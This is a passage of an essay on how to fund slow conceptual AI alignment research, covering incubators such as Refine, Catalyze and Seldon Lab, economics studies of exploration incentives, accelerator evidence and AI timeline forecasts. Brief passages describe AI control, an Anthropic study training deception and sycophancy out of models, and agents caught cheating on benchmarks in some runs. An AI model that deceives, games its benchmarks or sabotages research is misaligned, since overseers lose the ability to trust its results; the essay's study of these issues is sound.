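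Mehta thinks the funding system produces too little of the work the field needs most. In his view, nonprofit funders favor research credentials and bets that people already agree on, while investors favor security middleware, software that sits between a company and the AI models it uses. After Catalyze, he and Thibodeau joined a second accelerator, 50/50, where he says everyone in the AI safety group learned that strong funding required large sacrifices to their safety goals. He would like founders to get 6 to 12 months without having to think about fundraising. He suspects that a grant too small for the job can do harm by keeping a founder working on something she can't finish.

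This supports Wentworth's worry about what funders select for. But much of Coordinal's history supports moving quickly. Mehta's idea needed engineering more than years of thought, and waiting made it less valuable because AI companies were building similar tools. An early version of his system lost its purpose when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code. Mehta regrets showing his work to so few people. In his last months, he spent about $30,000 on computing and raised his system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. He thinks he should have done this six to ten months earlier, since a benchmark gives fast feedback and funders respond to benchmark results.

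An earlier deadline for a legible result might therefore have helped Coordinal more than it would help our researcher.

Dhyani's organization, Luthien, works on AI control. Researchers in this area assume that an AI system may be working against its users and look for ways to use it safely anyway. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had already developed much of the approach, so Luthien could begin by turning it into a tool that companies can use. Dhyani said he had enough funding for more than a year within three months of leaving Catalyze. In April 2026, Luthien was listed among the teams pitching at Seldon Lab's demo day.

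Luthien may have moved faster because another group had already spent time forming its agenda. But the two organizations differ in many other ways, such as Coordinal's changes of co-founder, so the comparison is weak evidence. Luthien's history also makes it hard to say what any one program achieved. Dhyani worked with the evaluation group METR while at MATS, then went to Catalyze and later Seldon, and all three programs could count Luthien as a success. LessWrong's *AI safety and entrepreneurship* lists around a dozen programs that help people start AI safety projects, so other founders could also attend several.

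### Seldon Lab

Seldon Lab is a for-profit accelerator that invests in AI security companies at the start of its program and introduces them to customers. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *Request For Startups, AI Security* gives the maximum investment as $500,000 per company, but the site warns that AI generated the text, so the figure may be wrong.

Seldon Labs' first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon says its companies raised more than $10 million in total and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI. It made these claims on a page asking for money, and we can't tell from them how much the companies would have raised without the program.

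Someone asked about this on the same page, and Esben Kran, one of Seldon's founders, replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That is less than 6 percent of $10 million. He also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round, which he said the company confirmed, and with keeping away a "predatory investor". He estimated that this investor would have had up to a 40 percent chance of destroying the company's mission within two years, but didn't explain the estimate.

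Kran claimed less influence over research direction. He said Seldon had less effect on its companies' strategy because the founders had strong opinions, which he thought were usually good, but it helped some of them find business models that could better support their mission. So by its founder's account, Seldon mostly helped people who already knew what they wanted to do.

Before demo day, Seldon Lab named four of the six teams in its second batch: 0labs, Weavemind, Gutenberg and Luthien. The projects included automated cyber defense for critical infrastructure, new approaches to AI control, and tools for observing what AI systems do. One of these tools was supposed to outperform Anthropic's Opus model at 1 percent of the cost, a claim simple enough to explain to an investor in one sentence. Because the announcement predates demo day, it doesn't show which teams raised money afterwards.

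Seldon's advertising also affects who applies. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Seldon Lab*, an information session for possible applicants, was advertised as covering what investors look for and how to present defensive technology so that it could grow into a very large business. It opened with the prediction that AGI security would become the second largest industry in history. This would appeal to a founder with a product for monitoring AI agents, but our researcher would probably decide not to apply.

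This may be fine for AI security, because a good monitoring tool could be useful long before anyone agrees on what a goal is. Seldon lists the danger that some companies will drift away from problems that matter for safety. But it isn't trying to help people form conceptual agendas, so we shouldn't count the lack of such agendas as a failure.

### Comparing the programs

| | Refine (2022) | Catalyze pilot (2024/25) | Seldon batch 1 | Seldon batch 2 (2026) |
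|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 months | About 3 months, partly online | Not stated | 3 months |
| Funding terms | About $3,000 a month, travel and housing; no equity | Stipend on request; chance of seed funding | Not stated | Upfront investment, reportedly up to $500,000 |
| Final test | Review by established researchers | Proposals to donors or pitch to investors | Not stated | Demo day |
| Type of project | New conceptual research | Mostly applied research and tools; 1 or 2 of 11 conceptual | AI security companies | AI security companies |
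| Known outcomes | 0 of 5 with a radically different agenda; about 25 posts | 11 organizations; Luthien active in April 2026; Coordinal wound down | More than $10 million raised and sales to two AI companies, by Seldon's count | 6 teams announced for demo day |

The outcomes in the last row measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which program worked best. Shimi compared his participants' ideas with those of the best conceptual researchers and reported a failure, while Catalyze and Seldon counted organizations and money and reported successes. If Shimi had counted the same way, he could have reported that two of his five participants had new research projects and a third had a field-building opportunity. By his measure, the eleven Catalyze organizations might also score close to zero.

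The people running each program reported most of its results themselves, often within a few months of its end. That is too early to see most failures, or an agenda that takes two or three years to form. In mid-2025, for example, Coordinal still looked like one of Catalyze's best results.

None of the programs followed a comparison group, although Catalyze could have done so with fairly little effort. It had more than 200 applicants, and it assessed teams again before the London phase. It could ask the people who narrowly missed a place what they are working on now. Experts could then compare their research with that of the people who got in, without knowing which group each piece came from.

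## Evidence from science funding and startup accelerators

No alignment program has followed a comparison group, but economists have found comparison groups for startup accelerators and for grants to biomedical scientists. They have also studied, in theory and in the laboratory, how to pay people who are looking for something new. The work on pay and grants mostly supports patience with early failure. The best accelerator studies suggest that a good three-month program can help a young company a lot, but neither they nor the other studies looked at people who were still trying to work out what a goal is.

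### Why a funder might ignore early success

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a funder and a worker over two periods. In each period the worker can use a familiar method, try a new one, or do nothing, and the period ends in success or failure. The funder sees the result but not what the worker did. At first, the new method is less likely to succeed than the familiar one. If it succeeds, the worker has reason to think it is better and uses it again, and if it fails, she goes back to the familiar one.

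Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one is equally likely to be a good method that succeeds 80 percent of the time or one that never succeeds, so a first attempt has a 40 percent chance of success. A worker who sticks with the familiar method can expect 1 success over two periods. If she tries the new one, she can expect 0.4 successes in the first period. In the second, she can expect 0.32 from the cases where the new method worked (0.4 × 0.8) and 0.3 from the cases where it failed and she went back to the familiar one (0.6 × 0.5). The total is 1.02, so trying the new method is slightly better, even though the first attempt will probably fail.

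Now suppose the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period. The familiar method gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 expected successes, and the new one gives 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72. A worker who earns a fixed sum for each success will now choose the familiar method. In the earlier model, early cuts ended hard projects that people had already started, but here they keep anyone from starting them.

Prizes have similar effects. With the same made-up numbers, the worker's chance of winning depends on what the funder rewards:

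| Result that earns the prize | Chance with the familiar method | Chance with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first period | 50% | 40% |
| Success in both periods | 25% | 32% |
| Failure in the first period | 50% | 60% |

A prize for early success therefore encourages the worker to use the familiar method, and a prize for succeeding twice encourages her to try the new one. A prize for early failure also encourages the new method, but she could win it by doing nothing, so the funder would have to reward later success as well.

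In Manso's model, the best contract for exploration pays nothing for early success. It pays for two successes in a row, and also for a success that follows a failure, because otherwise a worker who had failed once would have no reason to continue. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse. The contract pays for early failure itself only when that failure is better evidence than two successes that the worker tried something new.

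The funder also has to commit to this in advance. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of one-period contracts will get the worker to try it, because she can earn a reward for early success by using the familiar method and a reward for early failure by doing nothing. So a funder who reviews grants every three months and promises nothing beyond the next review might be unable to get researchers to explore, however much they offer.

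Other parts of Manso's model are more favorable to accelerators. The threat of dropping people also keeps them from doing nothing, so it can help when idleness is the bigger danger. Manso also shows that a worker who can't judge her own results needs feedback after the first period to know whether to go back to the familiar method, and accelerators offer a lot of feedback. He notes that founders with venture capital typically get most of their reward years later, when the company goes public or is bought, which is close to what his contract requires.

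A demo day might not discourage exploration if investors rewarded only early successes that a conventional project couldn't have produced. Manso finds that when a new method could produce a big success in the first period, the best contract might reward that success. This would be difficult to apply to alignment, because donors would need to recognize such a result.

A program may need to do more than announce that it tolerates failure. Bank of America once gave a team that ran experiments in its branches a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year only 10 percent of the experiments failed, because the team was trying to win over the rest of the bank and thought too many failures would count against it. Participants in an alignment incubator could easily reason the same way if they had to meet donors at the end of the program.

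Manso's model supports the slow view with a good argument about incentives, but it can't be used to estimate how long agendas take to form, because a period in the model could last three months or three years. It also assumes that everyone can tell success from failure when the period ends. Our researcher might finish her first year without knowing whether she had succeeded.

### Selling lemonade

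*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports laboratory experiments on this theory with 379 participants. Most of them ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, recipe, and color. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was outside the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade. A participant who moved there with the manager's expensive, sour, green lemonade would have to change several things before the move increased profits.

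The experimenters randomly assigned people to different pay schemes and recorded where they were selling in the last round:

| Pay scheme | Share who ended at the school |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 45% |
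| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

The last two rows leave out the people whose game ended early.

People who earned nothing for the first ten rounds spent 82 percent of those rounds away from the business district, compared with 51 percent for people who earned a share from the start. Despite their early losses, the first group made more profit over the whole game, averaging 111 francs (the experiment's currency) a round against 96.

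The fixed wage did worse than late rewards. People on a fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they explored less systematically. Only 55 percent kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those who would earn a share later. A two-year grant that nobody reviews looks more like the fixed wage than like late rewards, which worked best. Alignment researchers may need the later reward less than participants running a simulated lemonade stand do, because many of them already care a great deal about the answer.

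The threat of early termination is the closest match to a demo day, and it did a lot of damage. But Ederer and Manso say in a footnote that the damage depends on where they set the threshold. A player could earn the required 800 francs in ten rounds without exploring, so the safe choice was to stay in the business district. An alignment accelerator creates the same temptation to play it safe if a conventional project can easily impress its funders. A program that admits only unfamiliar ideas would reduce that temptation.

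The benefit of the payment to people who fail is less certain. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after round 10, including people whose game was about to end, they found no statistically significant difference between the groups with and without the payment. The harm from the threat itself was still clear.

The pay scheme might also have worked as a hint, since someone who earns nothing for ten rounds could guess that the experimenters wanted her to explore. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people two of the schemes and assigned each person one by a die roll. Of those who got the late reward, 69 percent still ended at the school. Researchers in China and Singapore have since registered *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, a repeat of the main experiment planned for March 2025 to April 2026. Its entry lists the study as ongoing.

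This experiment is good evidence that early performance pay and the threat of dismissal can discourage people from exploring, because it assigned the pay schemes at random. But players learned their exact profit after every round, got hints from customers, and could find the school within minutes. The game also had a best answer built into it. It would be a big step to conclude from this that an alignment researcher needs two years.

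### Howard Hughes and the National Institutes of Health

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for the same effect among working scientists. It compared the careers of investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a philanthropy, with those of similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Howard Hughes supports biomedical researchers for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH gives grants for projects with planned results, and researchers must apply for renewal after a fairly short period.

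They made the comparison fairer in two ways. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from their record, and gave more weight to the NIH scientists who looked most like appointees. Second, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, instead of comparing totals, so that if Howard Hughes investigators had published more all along, this would not count as an effect of the funding.

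The Howard Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the NIH group, and their work moved toward new topics. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. If Howard Hughes had simply picked better scientists, we would expect more good papers and fewer bad ones. More of both suggests that the investigators took bigger risks, although a group that publishes more will also tend to have more of both.

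Selection is still the main problem. Howard Hughes tries to find scientists who are about to do something important, and their output might have risen under any funder. Its reviewers may know about an exciting unpublished result or be impressed by a conversation, and neither would show up in a publication record. Ederer and Manso give this kind of worry as a reason for running a laboratory experiment, since real institutions usually don't assign incentives at random. The appointment also brings money and prestige, so we can't be sure how much the funder's patience contributed.

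Despite these doubts, this is probably the best evidence for long funding of research. It is fairly strong for people with an excellent record in a mature field. An experienced physicist who moves into alignment has such a record but would be working in an immature field, and most newcomers lack the record too. Howard Hughes gives long funding to people who have already produced results, whereas Benson-Tilsen's proposal to pay newcomers for one to four years would mostly fund people who haven't.

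Citations are also a better measure in biomedicine than they would be in alignment. Biologists who cite a paper have often used its method or built on its result, and even rival laboratories mostly agree on what counts as an experiment. In a preparadigmatic field such as alignment, a paper can get many citations because it belongs to the largest camp. If someone ran the same comparison on alignment researchers, short grants might do better only because they fund work in familiar approaches, which more people can readily cite.

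### Whether accelerators improve companies

Founders who get into a famous accelerator might have done well without it. In *Do Accelerators Work?*, Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019) therefore compared companies that got in with companies that nearly did. They used confidential records from three leading US accelerators for four cohorts from 2011 and 2012. Out of more than 3,100 applicants, 45 companies took part and another 217 reached the second-to-last round of selection.

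The directors considered the accepted and rejected companies almost indistinguishable before the program. One said that he and his partners had argued over the final choice for seven and a half hours. But the records showed some differences. For instance, companies whose founders had raised venture capital before had an estimated 69 percent chance of getting in, compared with 14 percent for other companies. Hallen and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to accepted companies that looked like rejected ones, and to rejected companies that looked like accepted ones.

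In three of the four cohorts, participants raised 171, 47 and 47 percent more money over the next two to three years than the companies that just missed out, and they raised it faster. In all four cohorts, participants were 21 to 35 percentage points more likely to be still operating or to have been acquired. Participants in the fourth cohort raised no more money than the companies that just missed out, and had a third less web traffic a year after demo day. The same accelerator's next cohort did much better, and its directors thought the program had been improving.

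Part of the gain could come from the accelerator's reputation, because investors may trust a company that a famous program has picked. If so, the program should help least when investors already have other evidence about the founders, but Hallen and colleagues found that teams with an experienced founder gained more in fundraising. They also interviewed participants, directors and mentors at eight accelerators, and concluded that founders learned a lot from consulting many outsiders in a short time. Founders might, for example, hear about a fatal problem with their market before spending a year on it.

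These results are more convincing than anything the alignment incubators have published about themselves, but we shouldn't rely on the exact percentages. The study has only 45 participants, and its statistical tests treat companies in the same cohort or applicant pool as related, which leaves eight groups. The adjustments also can't account for differences that aren't in the records, such as how well a founder interviewed.

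The larger problem for our question is that the study measured fundraising. This was the main measure that the accelerators' own directors used, but a program can raise it by teaching people to pitch. Raising 47 percent more money would give our researcher a longer runway, which would help if her agenda could keep forming after she founded an organization, but it wouldn't show that her ideas about goals had improved. So the study gives moderate support to the claim that a good short program helps an organization get started, and very little to the claim that it helps an agenda form.

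It is also a study of leading programs, which are unlike most others. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, about 60 to 80 percent of accelerators leave companies worse off than they would be without one, while a small group helps a great deal. The page lists Y Combinator, Techstars and Endless Frontier Labs, NYU's own program for science-based companies, in the best group. That is encouraging for accelerators that take on slow technical work, but NYU has an interest in the result.

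Other researchers are more positive about the average program. The Strategic Management Society's *Want Your Startup to Grow Consider the Design of Your Accelerator Program* describes a study of 8,580 startups and 408 accelerators in which companies that finished a program raised more capital, earned more revenue and created more jobs than companies that hadn't attended one. Both claims could be true, because a few very good programs can pull up an average. But founders who finish a program may have been stronger to begin with. The NYU researchers found that selection into accelerators matters a lot and better startups get into better programs.

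In the larger study, the effect also varied widely with a program's design. Chan, Patel and Phan looked at 1,442 ventures in 117 programs and attributed 11 to 14 percent of the variation in fundraising to which accelerator a venture attended. Most of the variation had other sources, but that share is large enough to make the choice of program important. If even half of all programs do harm, someone starting a new alignment incubator can't assume it will work because Y Combinator does.

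### Learning sooner that a company should close

People who defend short programs also say that a failed founder can quickly move on to something else. Sandy Yu (2020) studied this directly in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* In Yu's model, founders don't know how good their company is, and an accelerator helps them decide whether to continue by giving them information about the company's chances. Yu tested the model on about 900 companies from 13 accelerators and 900 similar companies that hadn't been through one.

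Yu concluded that feedback from accelerators helps founders learn earlier whether their company is viable. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Ksiazkiewicz reports that accelerators made investment and exit more efficient, so less money and time went into companies that would close anyway. Researchers at NYU Stern similarly found that the best programs help weaker startups shut down faster. This is moderately good evidence that short programs can produce useful information about ordinary startups.

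Yu's finding may be compatible with the higher survival rates that Hallen and colleagues found, because an accelerator could persuade its weakest companies to close while helping others avoid failure. If the comparison by Hallen and colleagues is fair, the second effect must have been larger in their four cohorts. Yu also studied a wider group of accelerators and used a different comparison group, companies that resembled the participants but might never have wanted to join.

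A quick decision to close a company can be wrong. Nobody can see how a closed company would have done, so Yu has to judge the accelerators' information partly by how the remaining companies do. That seems reasonable for startups, which face a market test that alignment ideas lack.

Suppose one startup in ten is sound, and 90 percent of the unsound ones get discouraging feedback but only 30 percent of the sound ones do. Out of 100 startups, 81 unsound and 3 sound ones will get discouraging feedback. A founder who gets it has a 3.6 percent chance of having a sound company, down from 10 percent, and should probably close.

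Now suppose that sound alignment ideas usually look confused for the first few months, so 80 percent of them get discouraging feedback, while unsound ideas get it as often as before. Out of 100 researchers, 81 with unsound ideas and 8 with sound ones will hear bad news. Each of them still has a 9 percent chance of being right, down from 10 percent, so they have learned almost nothing. If they all quit, the field loses 8 of its 10 sound ideas.

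We don't know which of these cases is closer to the truth for alignment. One reason for pessimism is that MATS applications are only weakly linked to mentors' later ratings. Another is that business mentors would have difficulty judging a definition of a goal.

### Whether the founders themselves improve

An accelerator could still be worthwhile for a founder whose first idea fails if it made her better at starting the next one. Yu later studied this question using records of applicants whom leading accelerators accepted or almost accepted. According to the abstract of a talk Yu gave at the China Innovation Entrepreneurship Seminar (2023), there was no consistent evidence that the programs improved founders' later careers as entrepreneurs. This was surprising because the same cohorts seemed to have helped the companies.

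The finding is some evidence against the hope that an alignment program will produce better founders even when it doesn't produce good agendas. It doesn't contradict the main claim for short programs, that they *find* good founders. A program could still show its organizers whom to back even if it taught participants nothing. None of the accelerator studies tests whether organizers can tell after three months who will have an important idea three years later.

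The accelerator evidence applies reasonably well to a startup that sells a tool for monitoring AI agents and can learn from its customers. Closing such a startup quickly could free skilled people for something better. For our researcher, the closest evidence is still the Howard Hughes study, but the scientists in that study worked in a field where they could find out when they were wrong.

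## How the expected date of advanced AI changes the choice

The scientists in the Howard Hughes study could spend years on a new topic because nobody expected their field to become obsolete in the meantime. Our researcher can't assume that about her own field. If she needs five years to work out what it means for a trained network to have a goal, and a company builds a system with dangerous goals in year three, her definition will come too late to affect that system's training. A modest result from the first year might have helped more. How much this should worry her depends on when advanced AI arrives, and current forecasts differ by more than twenty years.

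### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

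Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks easy to measure. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also wrote their update hurriedly and warn that it may contain modeling errors.

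These forecasts change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Someone who starts a five-year agenda today will probably see many more revisions before she finishes.

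Others expect advanced AI a little later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. He also admits that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take the subject more seriously.

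The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May, and the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. That median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, according to the institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's definition of AGI is AI that outperforms top-10-percent professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs.

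The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently, and an AI system could take over AI research without being able to do most other office jobs. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI that automates all white-collar work would have to be at least as capable as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel also answered months before METR's report came out. Lee points out that another prominent prediction, "AGI 2027" in this year's *State of AI Report*, doesn't define AGI, so it's hard to plan around.

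Recent forecasting errors give some reason to put less weight on the 2050 median. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a single test, and someone who is wrong about next year's models can still be right that the last few human skills will take decades to automate.

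### What a deadline does to a slow agenda

Suppose advanced AI has a constant hazard, meaning that if it hasn't arrived by the start of a month, its chance of arriving that month is the same whichever month it is. If the median arrival date is *m* years away, the chance that at least *t* years remain is 2^(−*t*/*m*), which is one-half for *m* years and one-quarter for 2*m* years.

A researcher could spend five years on an agenda or three months on a project. This comparison assumes that work has value only if it is finished before advanced AI arrives, and that neither choice affects the arrival date. If the median estimate for arrival is two years away, the agenda has an 18 percent chance of being finished in time and the project has a 92 percent chance, so the agenda has to be about 5.2 times as valuable to be the better choice. If the median is 24 years away, which is about what the expert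 panel expects, the agenda only has to be 1.15 times as valuable.

| Median years until arrival | Quick project ready in time | Slow agenda ready in time | Value the slow agenda needs, in quick projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3% | 27 |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 98% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 24 | 99% | 87% | 1.15 |

If the Superhuman AI Researcher is the deadline, someone who accepts the November forecast should use the first row.

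The table favors the slow agenda in one way, because a researcher could do twenty quick projects in five years. If the median forecast for advanced AI is two years away, she would finish about 9 of them on average before it arrived, so the slow agenda would have to be worth about 51 quick projects to compete. With a median of 24 years it would have to be worth about 21, and with no deadline 20, so it needs to be much more valuable than a quick project on any forecast. Moving the median from 24 years to 2 raises the requirement by a factor of about 2.4. This is much less than you would expect from the table, because later quick projects can miss the deadline too.

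Treating unfinished work as worthless undervalues the slow agenda. If our researcher's notes after two and a half years were already worth half as much as the finished agenda, the 5.2 in the table would fall to about 3.1.

A constant hazard is also too simple. In its August update, since superseded, the AI Futures Project gave Brendan Halstead's forecast for an Automated Coder as 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. That means that if it hasn't arrived by January 2030, there is an even chance it won't arrive in the next five years either. A constant hazard matching his 2030 figure would put the chance of no Automated Coder by January 2035 at only about 10 percent, compared with his 20 percent. People who expect AI soon can still think it might take a long time if it doesn't come soon, and that possibility favors slow work.

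### Shimi's reason for ending Refine

Shimi doubted Refine's target partly because of timelines. In Conjecture's review of the program, he argued that the central difficulty was finding out what people concretely need to do to solve alignment. Someone who trains new researchers instead leaves that question to the next generation.

Shimi thought this might be the right move on a problem with longer timelines, because the benefits of training people compound. He added that it might be right even on short timelines for someone with no ideas of their own. But he had a plan, and working out how to tackle alignment was already his team's job.

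This is an argument against training programs rather than against slow research. Shimi himself went back to work that was at least as fundamental as what he had asked of Refine's participants. A program delays whatever the participant does next by its own length. Suppose the median estimate for advanced AI is two years away, and an incubator takes three months to find someone who then needs five years. Her chance of finishing in time falls only from 18 to 16 percent. But if she also needs two years of technical study first, as Wentworth would expect of many newcomers, it falls to 8 percent.

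Short timelines therefore favor work that finishes early, but not necessarily short programs. If our researcher still needs nearly five years of thinking when a three-month accelerator ends, she won't finish her work in time.

### Replies from defenders of slow work

Defenders of slow agendas can answer that quick work on the wrong problem is worth little no matter when advanced AI arrives. If Bob's work on debate would make no difference to whether humanity survives, having it ready by 2027 doesn't help. This is true, but it assumes we already know which problems are the wrong ones. Some quick projects also become more valuable if advanced AI is close. A tool for catching misbehavior in existing models, for example, is more likely to work on next year's systems than on those of 2045.

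The same reply can also be used against slow work. If alignment needed 50 years, the scale Benson-Tilsen imagines, the chance of having that long would be 24 percent with a median of 24 years until advanced AI, and about 1 in 34 million with a median of two years.

Uncertainty about the forecasts favors the slow agenda. Someone who gives equal odds to a two-year median and a 24-year median should average the chances of finishing, not the required value ratios of 5.2 and 1.15. That gives 52 percent for the slow agenda and 95 percent for the quick project, so the agenda needs to be only about 1.8 times as valuable. Even if she is 90 percent confident in the shorter median, it needs to be only 3.8 times as valuable.

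But she could do quick projects first and start the slow agenda later if advanced AI still hasn't arrived. If the long forecast is right, waiting two years lowers her chance of finishing in time only from 87 to 82 percent. However, people who put off a slow agenda may never return to it. After two years of quick projects she might have a team, a reputation and funders who want more of the same. If everyone waits, nobody will have started when it turns out that there was time. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs AI to arrive after 2027 or has no fallback for a later arrival. A field with hundreds of people can prepare for both early and late arrival, which one researcher can hardly do.

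A deliberate slowdown would give slow work more time. With a two-year median, a two-year pause that began today would raise the slow agenda's chance of being ready from 18 to 35 percent. If such a pause has only a one in five chance of happening, the overall chance is 21 percent. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. So a researcher can reasonably hope for a slowdown, but it would be a mistake to choose a five-year agenda that only makes sense if one happens.

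### Whether AI could shorten agenda formation

AI assistants might help our researcher finish before the deadline, but AI companies use them too. In the formula, her chances depend only on the ratio of *t* to *m*, so they stay the same if assistants halve both the time her agenda takes and the time until advanced AI.

The best case for AI assistance comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August. The researchers had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each behavior, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks in advance and hid one more from the agents.

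Five agents then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour. Before trying again, it received a combined score for all the visible benchmarks, which was zero unless the method improved every one of them.

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on the secret benchmark. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers also proposed ideas, with up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of about six hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

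Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, but people had already set much of the research agenda by choosing the failure, explaining why it mattered and deciding how to measure progress. The agents mainly had to find a method, so the result doesn't show that AI can set its research direction without people. Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which Alice gave up on and Carol shied away from.

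If nobody has specified the failure, the agents have no score to improve. Our researcher could ask them to write a benchmark for whether a network has a goal, but the benchmark would assume a definition of a goal, which is what she is trying to find. The agents might then raise a score that measures the wrong thing. Even in the Anthropic study, agents that trained on only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalize, and the researchers caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. They could notice these problems partly because they had other benchmarks to check against, and our researcher has none.

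*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong on a larger scale, even if the AI isn't sabotaging the research. The AI's work could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. People would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system. In our researcher's case, an assistant might give her an elegant but wrong definition in the first week, and she could spend three years building on it.

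An assistant could still save her a lot of time on work she can check. It could search economics and systems biology for useful tools, check proofs, run small experiments, and play the breaker in Benson-Tilsen's game. Playing the breaker seems especially promising, because it's usually easier to see that a counterexample works than that a definition is right. But an assistant that learned from the existing literature may miss the same things that earlier researchers missed.

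Suppose such tasks make up 60 percent of her five years and an assistant does them ten times as fast. Her agenda would then take 2.3 years, and with a two-year median, her chance of finishing in time would rise from 18 to 45 percent. An infinitely fast assistant would raise it only to 50 percent, because her own thinking would still take two years.

These shares are invented, but Anthropic's experience suggests that large gains on individual tasks can produce much smaller gains overall. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, while the company's progress only about doubled. The comparison is rough because the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and progress also depends on computing power.

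AI may also get better at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, an ability forecasters call research taste. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at this, but the tests used tasks with verifiable answers. If the ability carries over to problems without such answers, AI could propose whole agendas, and a researcher who is slowly forming her own might not need to finish it.

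Someone would still have to judge those proposals. A person who has spent two years finding flaws in definitions of a goal would probably do this better than a beginner, especially if she has written down what failed and why.

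## Longer and staged programs

Our researcher can spend two years finding flaws in definitions of a goal only if someone pays her before she has a result, and few funders would do that for a stranger. Staged programs try to solve this by having the organizers get to know her in a short program before giving her more time to form an agenda.

In a full staged program, a researcher joins for a few weeks or months while the organizers watch how she thinks. They then decide whether to fund her for another year or two, without having to decide whether her idea is right. If funded, she may work on a different question from the one she arrived with. Near the end, people who understand the subject decide whether she has an agenda that deserves a team or more money. By then she should have notes, abandoned definitions and perhaps a theorem to show them.

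This is also a compromise on time. If the median estimate for advanced AI is two years away, the chance of having enough time for three months plus two years of work is about 46 percent, compared with 18 percent for a five-year agenda. But two years may not be enough, since Conjecture's full-time team needed almost that long.

### The PIBBSS and Iliad residency

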